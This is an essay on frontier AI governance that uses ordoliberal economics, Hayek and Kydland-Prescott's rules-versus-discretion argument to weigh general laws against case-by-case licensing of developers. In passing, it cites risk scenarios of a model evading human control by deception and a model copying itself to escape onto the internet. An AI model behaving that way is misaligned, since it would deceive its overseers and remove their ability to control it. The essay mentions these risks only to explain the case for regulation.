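# Standing rules or case-by-case licensing for frontier AI developers: the ordoliberal argument and its tests

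## Two ways to govern frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A government can control what they do in two broad ways. It can pass general laws on competition, liability and disclosure that apply equally to all of them, and let each company decide, within those laws, what to build and when to release it. Or it can appoint officials to examine each developer or model and decide whether it may go ahead. A country can do some of both, so the dispute is mostly about which to rely on more.

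Ordoliberalism, a German school of economics and law that formed around the economist Walter Eucken in Freiburg in the 1930s, provides a well-developed theory for preferring general laws. Ordoliberals want a strong state that sets and enforces the rules of competition but does not steer the economy. People who favour approval by officials tend to cite aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations, where nobody may start without permission.

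### The companies and what governments fear from them

There are few frontier AI developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would be audited twice a year under a US bill of June 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that few companies would be able to train true frontier models because of the resources required, according to the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Some legislators have added a revenue test to draw a sharper boundary. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the federal draft covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas California and New York use revenue only to identify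 a subgroup of "large" frontier developers.

Much of the worry is about what people could do with a very capable model, or what the model could do by itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and one that evades human control by deception. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues chose "could" because most of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

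A House bill of July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), has since put numbers on severity. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition leaves out much that governments also care about. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* lists privacy, the incentives of writers and artists, discrimination, democratic debate and the interests of nation-states among the possible targets of AI law, alongside the survival of humankind.

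Another concern is the power of the companies themselves. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Cory Booker called the concentration of the technology industry terrifying, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of technocracy combined with oligarchy, in which a handful of firms shape what people believe through systems whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. It is debatable how concentrated the industry is. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that a few mostly American firms control frontier models but that the rest of the industry is more fragmented. On a point that matters for the choice between rules and approval, the study adds that a state can watch a few large firms more easily than many small ones, but that large firms are also better placed to bring about regulatory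 capture, in which an authority comes to serve the firms it oversees.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Laws differ in how much they settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, settles nearly everything. The driver knows exactly how fast she may go, and the police officer needs only a measuring device to enforce the limit. A standard is a broadly worded legal test, such as "drive carefully", whose meaning is decided when someone applies it. Careful driving may mean 30 km/h in fog and 60 km/h on a clear day, and a driver who misjudges the right speed learns of her mistake in court.

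Discretion is an official's power to decide a particular case by judgement, within limits set by law. For example, an official deciding whether to permit a street closure for a party weighs the noise and traffic and may say yes or no. A judge applying a standard such as "drive carefully" also uses judgement, but must decide whether the driver met the standard, while the official may have several lawful answers to choose from.

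Ordoliberals want general laws, called framework rules, that are published and lasting, apply to every firm in a class, and leave particular business decisions to the firms.

Timing is a separate matter. Lawyers use *ex ante* for what comes before the conduct or the harm and *ex post* for what comes after. A driving test is ex ante because people must pass it before driving alone. Compensation after a crash is ex post. A speeding fine falls between the two because it follows the conduct but does not require an accident.

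Whether a regulator acts in advance or afterwards does not determine whether it applies a fixed rule or uses discretion. A driving licence, for example, is permission in advance, but the criteria are public and the clerk cannot turn away someone who has passed. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a similar licence for AI, which a developer would get and keep by demonstrating compliance with a specified set of safety standards.

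In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed another scheme, the Ban Superintelligence Act, together with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Developers would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, and the head of the department would have total authority to define "advanced", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Both schemes are forms of licensing, which bans an activity until an authority approves it, but they differ enormously in how much they leave to the official.

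Competition law has the opposite combination. Competition authorities mostly act after the conduct has happened, but a phrase like "abuse of a dominant position" gives them wide discretion over what counts as abuse and which firms to pursue.

The table sorts the five instruments of AI governance by timing and judgement. The least familiar is negotiated oversight, in which a developer lets officials examine a model and influence its release although no statute requires it to.

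| Instrument | When it acts | What decides the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition law | Mostly after the conduct, though merger review comes before the deal | Officials and judges give content to broad standards such as "abuse" |
| Liability | After the harm | A court applies a standard such as "reasonable care", or a fixed rule that the developer pays regardless of fault |
| Disclosure | Before or around release, then at intervals | Largely fixed rules on what a developer must publish, with no approval to wait for |
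| Licensing | Before training or before release | An official grants or refuses permission, on anything from a published checklist to free judgement |
| Negotiated oversight | Before release, at the government's request | Officials use discretion and the developer bargains with them |

One statute can combine several of these. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were debating in September 2026 whether a draft bill should let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is a standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a power in the same draft to block models, which is a form of approval.

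### How the dispute arose

The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The transcript already contains most of the later argument.

Altman himself proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and compared it with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. Marcus preferred a process like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. A developer would make a safety case to outside scientists before releasing a product to 100 million people. According to the law firm Pillsbury,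 four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Richard Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Booker.

Others at the hearing had doubts. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She told Graham she didn't think there should be a new agency, though she later told Booker she could envision one. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover a tool with so many uses. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said that regulators fail five times for every success. He thought a new agency without its own scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists. His own list of proposals began with transparency. He wanted developers to test their systems, disclose the known risks and give independent researchers access.

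Senator Josh Hawley offered the sharpest alternative. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress should not instead create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that litigation can take a decade or more, though he did not want to rule out lawsuits. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

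Later that year Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the licensing idea in more detail. They argued that licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

Congress did not create the agency, and by 2025 attention had shifted to disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California and New York passed laws based largely on disclosure.

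Government approval returned in 2026, at first without a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that followed a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that by early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

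### The case for each side

Those who prefer general rules argue that an authority that must approve each release has to learn from its own applicants, because the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a regulator without enough expertise is more open to capture. Each approval is also worth a great deal of money, and the leading companies can spend the most to get it. Altman and Marcus both told the senators that a large company could bear regulatory burdens that would stop a small one. A licence meant to restrain powerful firms may therefore protect them from rivals.

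Framework rules offer no such prize. Each developer knows in advance what the law requires and that its competitors must meet the same requirements. Developers also have the best information, and they have a reason to use it if they must pay for the damage they cause. Errors are easier to contain when developers choose different precautions, whereas a mistaken licensing criterion binds the whole industry at once and may become difficult to change before anyone understands the technology.

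Supporters of prior approval start from the size of the possible harm. A court cannot compensate people killed by an engineered epidemic, as it can someone whom a bank's AI system wrongly refused a loan, and a fine would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues add three reasons why frontier models are hard to govern after the fact: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and a model can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. A legislature cannot write a precise rule against a danger that nobody has yet found, but an examiner with access to the model may find it and hold back the release. The developer gains from releasing early and would not bear all the harm from a disaster. Governments require aircraft makers and drug companies to get approval first, even though these companies,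 like AI developers, know their products better than any official does.

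## The ordoliberal theory of a competitive order

Ordoliberals came to prefer general rules by watching cartels, in which competing firms agree to fix prices or divide a market. Germany had 4 cartels in 1865, about 600 on the eve of the First World War and 2,100 in 1930, according to *Taming Giants* (Küsters and Oakes, 2021). They covered coal, steel, machinery, chemicals, textiles, paper and food, and many later became monopolies. From 1925 a single conglomerate, I.G. Farben, dominated the chemical industry. The German Supreme Court had given cartels legal support, and most economists thought free markets inevitably produced big firms. The Prussian economist Gustav Cohn declared in 1905 that "giants have been born from the freedom of competition".

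The state tried to control the cartels. A 1919 law put miners' delegates into the management of the compulsory coal syndicate to represent the public interest. Eucken (2006), in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, the English version of a 1949 essay, says this failed because the miners often accepted higher coal prices in return for higher wages. A 1923 cartel regulation also failed, he argues, because Germany's tax, trade and company law kept producing monopolies for civil servants to supervise, and because those civil servants had too little support within the government.

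Between 1933 and 1936 the Nazis forced firms into another 1,600 cartel agreements under strict state supervision. Küsters and Oakes report that the regime took over existing cartels easily and that several dominant firms secured protection by giving it organisational help, though firms differed in how far they took part. Scholars still debate how much the cartels helped Hitler into power, but the ordoliberal conclusion requires only that a dictator can easily direct an industry already organised for central direction.

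Eucken founded the ordoliberal school with two lawyers, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth (Vanberg 2004, *The Freiburg School*). Böhm knew cartels from his work in the cartel section of the economics ministry.

### The order and the process

Eucken asked how a modern industrial economy could have an order that was both humane and productive. His answer distinguishes the economic order from the economic process. The order is the set of forms within which business takes place, such as contract law, the monetary system and the kinds of market that exist. The process is what happens within those forms every day, such as how much steel a mill makes, what it charges and whom it hires. Eucken wanted the state to shape the order and leave the process to households and firms.

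Nineteenth-century governments had left both to private hands. They passed strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents, so Eucken rejected the idea that the state was absent under laissez-faire. But they assumed that a sound economic order would grow by itself within those laws. Monopolies grew instead, because firms would rather make agreements with their competitors than compete. Eucken's example is three bakers in a thirteenth-century town, who could agree on a price. Once such groups exist, they press for tariffs and other favours, which make them stronger, and the state ends up intervening for whoever has the most influence. According to Pies (2011), in *Walter Eucken als Klassiker der Ordnungsethik*, Eucken argued as early as 1932 that this sort of intervention weakens the state, although its supporters hope it will strengthen the state.

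A law that makes every frontier AI developer publish its test results would belong to the order, while a ministry's decision to let one developer release its model in March and make another wait until June would belong to the process. A general ban on releasing models that fail a certain test is harder to place, because it limits what firms may do but applies to all of them and lets each find its own way of passing.

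### The eleven principles

According to *Walter Eucken's principles of economic policy today*, Eucken drew up eleven principles for a competitive economy after losing faith in both classical liberalism and socialism. He explained them most fully in his *Principles of Economic Policy*, published in 1952, two years after his death. Seven constitutive principles create the competitive order, and four regulative principles correct faults that remain even when that order works.

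| Principle | What it requires | Why Eucken wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Constitutive* | | |
| Working prices | Every economic law should help prices to form under competition | Prices tell millions of firms and households what is scarce |
| Stable money | The money supply must not swing with bank lending | Inflation and deflation distort all prices at once |
| Open markets | Neither the state nor private groups may keep newcomers out | Monopolies are hard to keep up when anyone can enter |
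| Private property | Firms own what they produce with | Owners can plan for themselves, and competition keeps them in check |
| Freedom of contract | People choose whom to deal with and on what terms, but may not use contracts to form cartels | Competition needs free choice, and cartels remove it |
| Liability | Whoever takes the profit must also bear the loss and the damage | Owners take more care, and bad firms fail |
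| Constancy of policy | Governments change the framework rarely | Firms invest for the long term only if they can rely on the law |
| *Regulative* | | |
| Monopoly control | An independent office dissolves avoidable monopolies and supervises the rest | Some markets have room for only one efficient firm |
| Correction of incomes | Taxes redistribute some income | Competition can leave poor households without necessities |
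| Correction of costs imposed on others | The state limits what firms may do where outsiders bear the cost | A firm's own accounts leave these costs out |
| Abnormal supply | The state may set a minimum wage | When wages fall, poor families may work more hours, which pushes wages down further |

The first principle takes priority over the others. Eucken called it the basic principle of the economic constitution and wanted governments to test every economic measure against it, because one intervention affects the whole price system. If a government holds down interest rates, for example, it changes which investments look profitable in every industry.

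Eucken meant the principles to be adopted together, and several of them do harm on their own. Private property without competition gives a monopolist power over everyone who has to buy from him. Freedom of contract without open markets lets firms agree not to compete. Monopoly control cannot succeed if patents, tariffs and taxes create monopolies faster than an office can supervise them, which is how Eucken explained Germany's failure to control monopolies in the 1920s.

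The principle of open markets bears most directly on licensing. Eucken listed "license systems with demand tests" among the ways states close markets. Under these systems, a newcomer may start only if an official finds that the trade needs another firm. He conceded that firms inside a closed market may still compete, as German tobacco suppliers did in the 1930s. But closure makes it easier for them to form a monopoly, and it keeps out capital and workers that would otherwise enter. It also shifts part of the task of selecting firms from consumers to the office that controls entry. Eucken counted a change from import licences to customs duties as progress, because a foreign firm that pays the duty can still sell.

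A licence that depends on whether an AI model is dangerous differs from one that depends on whether the market needs another firm. Eucken's objection applies to a safety licence only to the extent that it keeps out developers who could have competed safely. An expensive licensing procedure might do that even if its stated purpose has nothing to do with competition.

Under the liability principle, an owner who must pay for a failed investment examines it more closely beforehand, and an owner who still chooses badly loses control of the resources. Eucken also thought that liability would slow the growth of giant companies, since a buyer would hesitate to take over a firm if doing so made it liable for that firm's debts. He accepted limited liability for small shareholders who have no say in management but opposed it for those who control a company. He was writing mainly about business losses.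 The injuries a frontier model might cause to strangers fall as much under his principle about costs imposed on others as under the liability principle, and he did not rely on liability alone to deal with such costs.

### Competition and power

Eucken and Böhm wanted competition to limit power as well as to promote efficiency. Böhm called competition the most ingenious instrument in history for stripping people of power. A buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can go to another, so no seller can dictate terms, and no official has to find out who is abusing whom. In a 1958 essay excerpted in Ordnungspolitisches Portal's *Fathers of regulatory policy*, Böhm argued that whoever holds market power must keep interfering with other people's freedom to compete in order to defend it, and that the poorest bear the burden in the end.

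Böhm gave this idea a legal form, which he called the private-law society. Its members have equal rights under a common private law, and they cooperate by making contracts. Nobody may command anybody else except by agreement. The government has authority over all of them, but its task is to maintain that law, and it must resist the groups that constantly ask it for privileges. A cartel breaks this arrangement from within, because it uses a contract between a few firms to govern customers and competitors who never signed it.

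Böhm saw the standard terms of German trade associations replacing more and more of the official law of sale. By the 1930s, a trader who bought from several industries dealt with each under a different set of private rules. In a passage that Eucken quotes, Böhm judged the law more fragmented than it had been before German unification, but he thought the content of the new rules was a worse problem. The old state codes had tried to balance the interests of buyer and seller, while the associations wrote terms that favoured their own members. Many associations also sent disputes to private arbitration to keep them out of the national courts.

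Eucken called the wider connection the interdependence of orders. Fischer, in *Staat, Recht und Verfassung im Denken von Walter Eucken*, credits him as the first to see that the economic order is tied to the orders of the state, the law and society. The influence runs both ways. Firms with economic power obtain favourable laws, and a state that directs the economy gains power over citizens that a constitution may be unable to limit. Küsters and Oakes recount that the economist Wilhelm Röpke, who was close to the Freiburg group, opposed nationalising key industries after the war because the next power-hungry leader could have used them to wage another.

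Eucken's second reason for opposing nationalisation was that it gives the supervisors a stake in the industry they supervise. A state railway charges monopoly prices like a private one, and it can also use the law against its competitors, as the German railway did when road transport appeared. A government that uses frontier models in its own ministries and also decides when companies may release them would have a milder conflict of interest of the same kind.

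### As-if competition and the monopoly office

Eucken wanted the dominant form of competition to be what he called complete competition, in which buyers and sellers alike plan as if they could not affect the price. A wheat farmer plans this way because his harvest is too small to affect it. Eucken compared complete competition to a race in which the runners go side by side, whereas oligopolists, the few large sellers in a concentrated market, fight man to man. They sell below cost to ruin a rival, or they cut off his suppliers.

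He offered officials two ways to tell whether a firm has market power. They can ask the firm how it plans. If a machine maker expects to sell its machines for 500 marks because that is the going price, it is probably competing. They can also look from outside for conduct that would make no sense under complete competition, such as destroying stocks or punishing customers who deal with a rival. For example, if the price of raw silk falls sharply and a manufacturer doesn't lower the price of its silk goods, it probably has market power.

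Some firms will have such power whatever the law does. A town has room for only one gas supplier, and precision scales may have only one maker because a second factory could not cover its costs. Eucken proposed a monopoly office for these cases, which would be independent of the economics ministry and subject only to the law. He thought it as indispensable as the Supreme Court. The office would make powerful firms behave as if they faced complete competition, a standard later writers call "as-if competition".

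His example of a chemical company that is the only supplier of a medicine shows how much authority the office would have. The office would forbid the company to use standard terms that left customers worse off than ordinary law would. The company could not refuse to supply a customer, offer loyalty rebates, sell below cost to drive out a rival or charge different customers different prices for the same product. Article 102 of the EU treaty, on abuse of dominance, covers many of the same practices. The office would also set the price, say 3 marks, at the level where demand equals supply and the last unit sold just covers its own cost. It would lower the price from time to time to force the company to modernise, even if a company that had neglected improvements then made a loss.

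These are orders to a single firm, and issuing them takes a great deal of judgement. The office decides which firms are dominant. It has to estimate costs from the company's own figures, which Eucken admitted are unreliable. He proposed similar powers over patents. The owner would have to license the invention to any serious applicant for a reasonable fee, and the patent office would set the terms if the two sides could not agree.

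Eucken thought an office with such powers would have few firms to supervise, and so would succeed where German cartel supervision had failed. Open markets and the ban on cartels would already have removed most monopolies, and with them most of the lobbying. But if powerful firms are numerous or well connected, his own account of the 1920s implies that they will influence the office as well.

Industries with only a handful of sellers, as frontier AI has today, were a harder case for Eucken. His colleague Leonhard Miksch wanted the state to supervise oligopolies specially. Others thought that this would ask too much of the state and that a strict monopoly office would be enough. Eucken's essay presents both views and gives the second more space. He imagines seven cement companies left over from a dissolved cartel. None has a reason to destroy the others, because predatory methods are illegal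 and a company that won by fair means would then come under full supervision. The threat of action by the office disciplines them without daily orders. It is less certain that this threat would work in an industry where the prize for winning is very large.

Eucken also accepted limits on firms that have no market power. Competition makes a factory count its own costs carefully and ignore those it imposes on others. His examples in *Principles of Economic Policy* include American landowners who damaged the soil and climate of whole regions by clearing forests, chemical works that polluted rivers, and employers who endangered their workers' health. He thought the state should restrict the freedom of such firms, provided it could identify the harm precisely. The magazine Law & Liberty counts environmental protection among the measures this principle allows. Safety rules for dangerous AI models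 fit easily into the same category, but the principle is harder to apply to harms that nobody can yet specify, which are the ones supporters of licensing have in mind.

### Hayek and the rule of law

When the economist Friedrich Hayek took up a chair at Freiburg in 1962, he said that one of his chief tasks would be to continue what Eucken and his friends had begun there (Vanberg, 2012, *Hayek in Freiburg*). But Eucken feared private power above all, while Hayek worried more about how little any authority can know and about officials who could treat citizens as they liked.

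Hayek judged law by whether people could foresee how the state would use force against them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he compared general laws to the rules of the road, which let drivers choose where to go, and central planning to an official who tells each driver which road to take. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) adds that laws should be known in advance, apply equally to everyone and leave disputes to independent courts.

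This test permits more regulation than one might expect. Hayek saw no objection in principle to factory safety laws that bind every employer equally, although he thought many of them unwise. He even accepted permits for certain professions and for the sale of poisons or firearms, as long as everyone who met the published conditions had a right to the permit, enforceable in court. An AI licence would pass the test on the same terms, but not if it depended on an official's view of what counts as "advanced" AI.

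Applying the same test, Hayek distrusted discretionary action against particular monopolies, which Eucken considered essential. Hayek preferred general rules, such as making contracts in restraint of trade unenforceable. A developer could therefore cite both Hayek and Eucken against case-by-case licensing, but only Hayek against an office that set its prices.

### Why a state should bind itself

Eucken defended constancy of policy on the ground that frequent policy changes discourage investment. He added that they encourage firms to merge, since a large group can spread political risk better than a small company. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott later gave a more formal argument for binding rules. Earlier economists had favoured rules because governments know too little about the effects of their policies. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) showed that discretion can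 produce worse results even when officials understand those effects perfectly and want only the public good.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, but once the houses exist, its best option is to build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build. Warning them that no help will come does not stop them, because those who have seen earlier rescues will treat the warning as what the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls "cheap talk".

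The same thing can happen to a government that promises to refuse unsafe projects. Suppose a developer can build a model carefully or cheaply. Both versions are equally useful, but the cheap one may injure people who have nothing to do with the developer. The amounts are invented and in billions of dollars, and "expected harm" is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

| | Careful version | Cheap version |
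| --- | --- | --- |
| Development cost | 6 | 4 |
| Developer's revenue if released | 9 | 9 |
| Benefit to society if released, including that revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm to others | 0 | 7 |
| Developer's profit if released | 3 | 5 |
| Society's net gain if released | 4 | −1 |
| Society's net gain if refused | −6 | −4 |

The government announces that it will refuse the cheap version. The developer spends 4 billion building it anyway, then applies for approval. That money is gone whatever the official decides, so she approves, because society then loses 1 billion instead of the 4 billion it would lose if she refused. The developer foresaw this and chose the cheap version because it would make a profit of 5 billion instead of 3 billion.

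Now suppose a statute forbids the release and the official cannot make an exception. The developer would lose 4 billion on the cheap version, so it builds the careful one. No release has to be refused, and society gains 4 billion.

Kydland and Prescott express the official's mistake in a formula. Let S be society's net gain, x₁ what the developer does in the first period, x₂ what it does in the second, and π₂ the government's decision in the second period. An official who decides in the second period takes x₁ as given. She considers how π₂ affects S directly and through x₂. A plan made at the beginning has to include one more term:

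(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first bracket is the effect of the expected decision on what the developer builds. The second is the value of that change to society. The official's method gives the best result only if one of them is zero. In the example neither is, since the developer's choice of version depends on what it expects her to do. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

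Discretion can also hurt a careful developer. Once the developer has spent 6 billion, an official could demand concessions worth 5 billion in return for approval. The developer would agree, because the remaining 4 billion of revenue is better than none, but it would lose 2 billion overall. A developer that expected this would never start. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were similarly holding back from new sources because they expected price controls later.

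In the example, a binding rule improves matters only if the expected harm from the cheap version is between 2 billion and 10 billion. If the harm were lower, the cheap version would be better for society. If it were higher, the official would refuse the cheap version even after the money had been spent, and the developer would know that. A promise to refuse the worst dangers is therefore believable without a binding rule, as long as the official recognises the danger and can withstand the developer's lobbying. Liability could also solve the problem. A developer that had to pay for the expected harm would lose 2 billion on the cheap version, so it would choose the careful one on its own, provided it had the money to pay.

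The argument does not favour liability or disclosure over licensing as such, since a licensing law with fixed criteria limits the official's discretion just as firmly. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a government departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress might pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. They made an exception for emergencies, and for frontier AI that exception could be large. If dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, as Anderljung and colleagues argue, a two-year delay would leave an outdated rule in force when it mattered most. But an official who could declare an emergency would regain much of her discretion.

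## Objections to ordoliberalism and the replies

### Schumpeter and the temporary monopoly

Eucken wanted his monopoly office to make a dominant company behave as if it faced complete competition. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought complete competition was the wrong model. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that people grow richer mainly because firms develop new products and methods, which is expensive and often fails. Firms take the risk because they hope to earn unusually high profits for some years, and large firms can best afford the failures. The high profits attract competitors, until one of them has a better idea and takes over the market. Schumpeter called this process creative destruction.

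If he was right, Eucken's order to the medicine company could do harm. Suppose the company spent 100 million marks developing the medicine and can make each packet for 3 marks. If the office sets the price at 3 marks, the company never gets its 100 million back, and other companies will hesitate to look for new medicines.

Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, applied Schumpeter's argument to technology companies in 2025. It listed firms that once looked unbeatable, including Nokia, BlackBerry, Yahoo, Netscape and Myspace, and advised regulators to be more patient. But a list of fallen firms is weak evidence without a list of firms that stayed dominant. Microsoft, for example, has dominated operating systems for personal computers since the 1980s. Avenir Suisse also acknowledges that online platforms tend towards concentration, because a marketplace becomes more attractive as more buyers and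 sellers use it.

Erich Hoppmann, who took over Hayek's chair at Freiburg in 1968, rejected the model of complete competition. The lawyer Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker explains why in *Evolution und freiheitlicher Wettbewerb* (Vanberg, 2009), a memorial volume for Hoppmann. Firms that cannot vary their products or prices cannot compete, so the model leaves out the competition it should explain. Hoppmann saw competition as a contest between firms that push ahead and firms that imitate them. He agreed with Hayek that this contest reveals things nobody knew before, so an official cannot work out what a firm would have done under competition and order the firm to do it. Hoppmann wanted the law to forbid restraints on competition through general rules and never to simulate competition's results.

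Vanberg, in *Consumer Welfare, Total Welfare and Economic Freedom*, also discards complete competition but keeps another Freiburg idea, performance competition, in which a firm can succeed only by serving its customers better. Under such rules, a firm may gain a monopoly by inventing something, but it may not keep it by paying shops to turn away a rival's product.

This answers most of Schumpeter's objection, because a successful inventor keeps the profits until someone does better. But it also gives up something Eucken valued, the power to set a monopolist's price. Opening the market to newcomers does not make gas cheaper in a town with room for only one supplier. Eucken's office could lower the price, but an official who must not simulate competition has no obvious way to decide what the price should be.

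### The Chicago School and the protection of competitors

The Chicago School, a group of American economists and lawyers, attacked competition law for protecting competitors at the expense of customers. If a supermarket chain sells groceries for 5 per cent less than corner shops, a law that protects the shops' market share makes shoppers pay more. Robert Bork set out the argument in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He wanted courts to judge business conduct by its effect on consumer welfare. He thought that most of the conduct they punished, apart from price cartels and mergers that create monopolies, did not harm consumers.

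Selling below cost to ruin a competitor was one example. The large firm loses money on every sale, and when it raises its price again, banks will finance a newcomer. Bork also argued that a monopolist cannot increase its profit by extending its monopoly to a neighbouring market. Suppose customers will pay 100 for a machine and its maintenance, and independent mechanics charge 20 for maintenance. The only maker of the machine can charge 80 for it. If the maker takes over maintenance and charges 40, customers will pay only 60 for the machine, so the maker gains nothing.

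Coniglio (2017), in *Rejecting the Ordoliberal Standard of Consumer Choice*, argues that European courts still protect consumers' freedom to choose when they should protect consumer welfare.

Mestmäcker replies that Bork's conclusions follow from his assumptions. Bork judged real companies with a model in which firms have no strategies, so it is unsurprising that he found few strategies harmful. Mestmäcker adds that the 2008 financial crisis refuted the belief that efficient capital markets make up for restraints on competition. This second point is weaker, because the crisis showed that banks can misjudge risk badly, not that they refuse to lend to a monopolist's challengers.

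Vanberg has a different reply, which does not depend on whether Bork's economics is right. Supporters of the effects-based approach want authorities to forbid only conduct that harms or could harm competition or consumers. A per se rule instead bans a type of conduct without proof of harm in the particular case. An authority that predicted effects perfectly would do better without per se rules, but real authorities make mistakes. Vanberg therefore draws on Hayek and the economist Ronald Heiner to compare how often each method goes wrong.

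Suppose dominant companies run 100 loyalty rebate schemes, which reward customers for buying everything from one supplier, and 80 of the schemes are harmful. A ban on all of them wrongly prohibits the 20 harmless ones. An authority that examines each scheme and judges correctly three times out of four makes 25 mistakes. It has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make fewer mistakes than the ban. If all mistakes are equally serious, a rule banning the practice is better than case-by-case review whenever the share of harmless cases is smaller than the authority's error rate.

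A lawmaker can also refine the rule. The economist Wolfgang Kerber proposed looking for rules with the best amount of detail. For example, exempting companies with less than half the market might reduce the 20 mistakes to 12. But each exemption makes the rule harder to apply, and errors in judging market shares may undo some of the improvement. Vanberg welcomes the proposal because a detailed rule is still a rule that a company can read before acting. Under the effects-based approach, the company has to guess what an economist will later predict about its contract.

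Vanberg's argument supports rules over case-by-case judgement, but it gives lawmakers no basis for choosing which rules to adopt. A rule that permits every loyalty rebate is as predictable as one that forbids them all. If 80 of the 100 schemes were harmless, Bork's permissive rule would lead to fewer mistakes than the ban. Ordoliberals therefore need evidence about the effects of business practices as much as their critics do. They need it when the law is drafted, while the effects-based approach also requires it in every case.

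Ordoliberals also do not have to reject consumer welfare as a goal. Ducci (2023), in *Consumer Welfare and the Competitive Process*, argues that both sides confuse the goal of competition law with the test a court should apply. A legislature that wants lower prices can still conclude that the best way to get them is to forbid certain conduct without calculating its effect on prices.

### Whether the strong state is democratic

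The French philosopher Michel Foucault lectured on the ordoliberals in 1978 and 1979. Earlier liberals had asked the state to leave room for the market. Foucault thought the ordoliberals went further and made the market the standard for organising and judging the state itself. In *The Philosophy of Social Market Economy*, Goldschmidt and Rauchenschwandtner find his reading very faithful to the texts, apart from some simplifications. Foucault was describing this way of governing more than condemning it, but voters have less to decide if the market sets the standard for the state.

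The political scientist Werner Bonefeld (2012), in *Freedom and the Strong State*, objects that the ordoliberals wanted to protect the market from democratic demands, if necessary with emergency powers. They feared both cartels and insecure workers who demand welfare and guaranteed jobs. They thought a strong state had to resist both and make people willing to accept what the market brings. Röpke hoped to win this acceptance by giving workers property, vegetable gardens and a place in a small community.

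Some of his quotations are damning. The sociologist Alexander Rüstow called in 1929 for a dictatorship "within the bounds of democracy". Eucken hoped in 1932 that the state would free itself "from the influence of the masses". Alfred Müller-Armack, who later coined the term "social market economy", praised the Nazi regime in 1933. Rüstow, by contrast, went into exile when Hitler came to power. In *Authoritarian Liberalism*, Bonefeld (2017) adds that the ordoliberals agreed with Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazi party, that the state must be the dominant partner in its relationship with the market.

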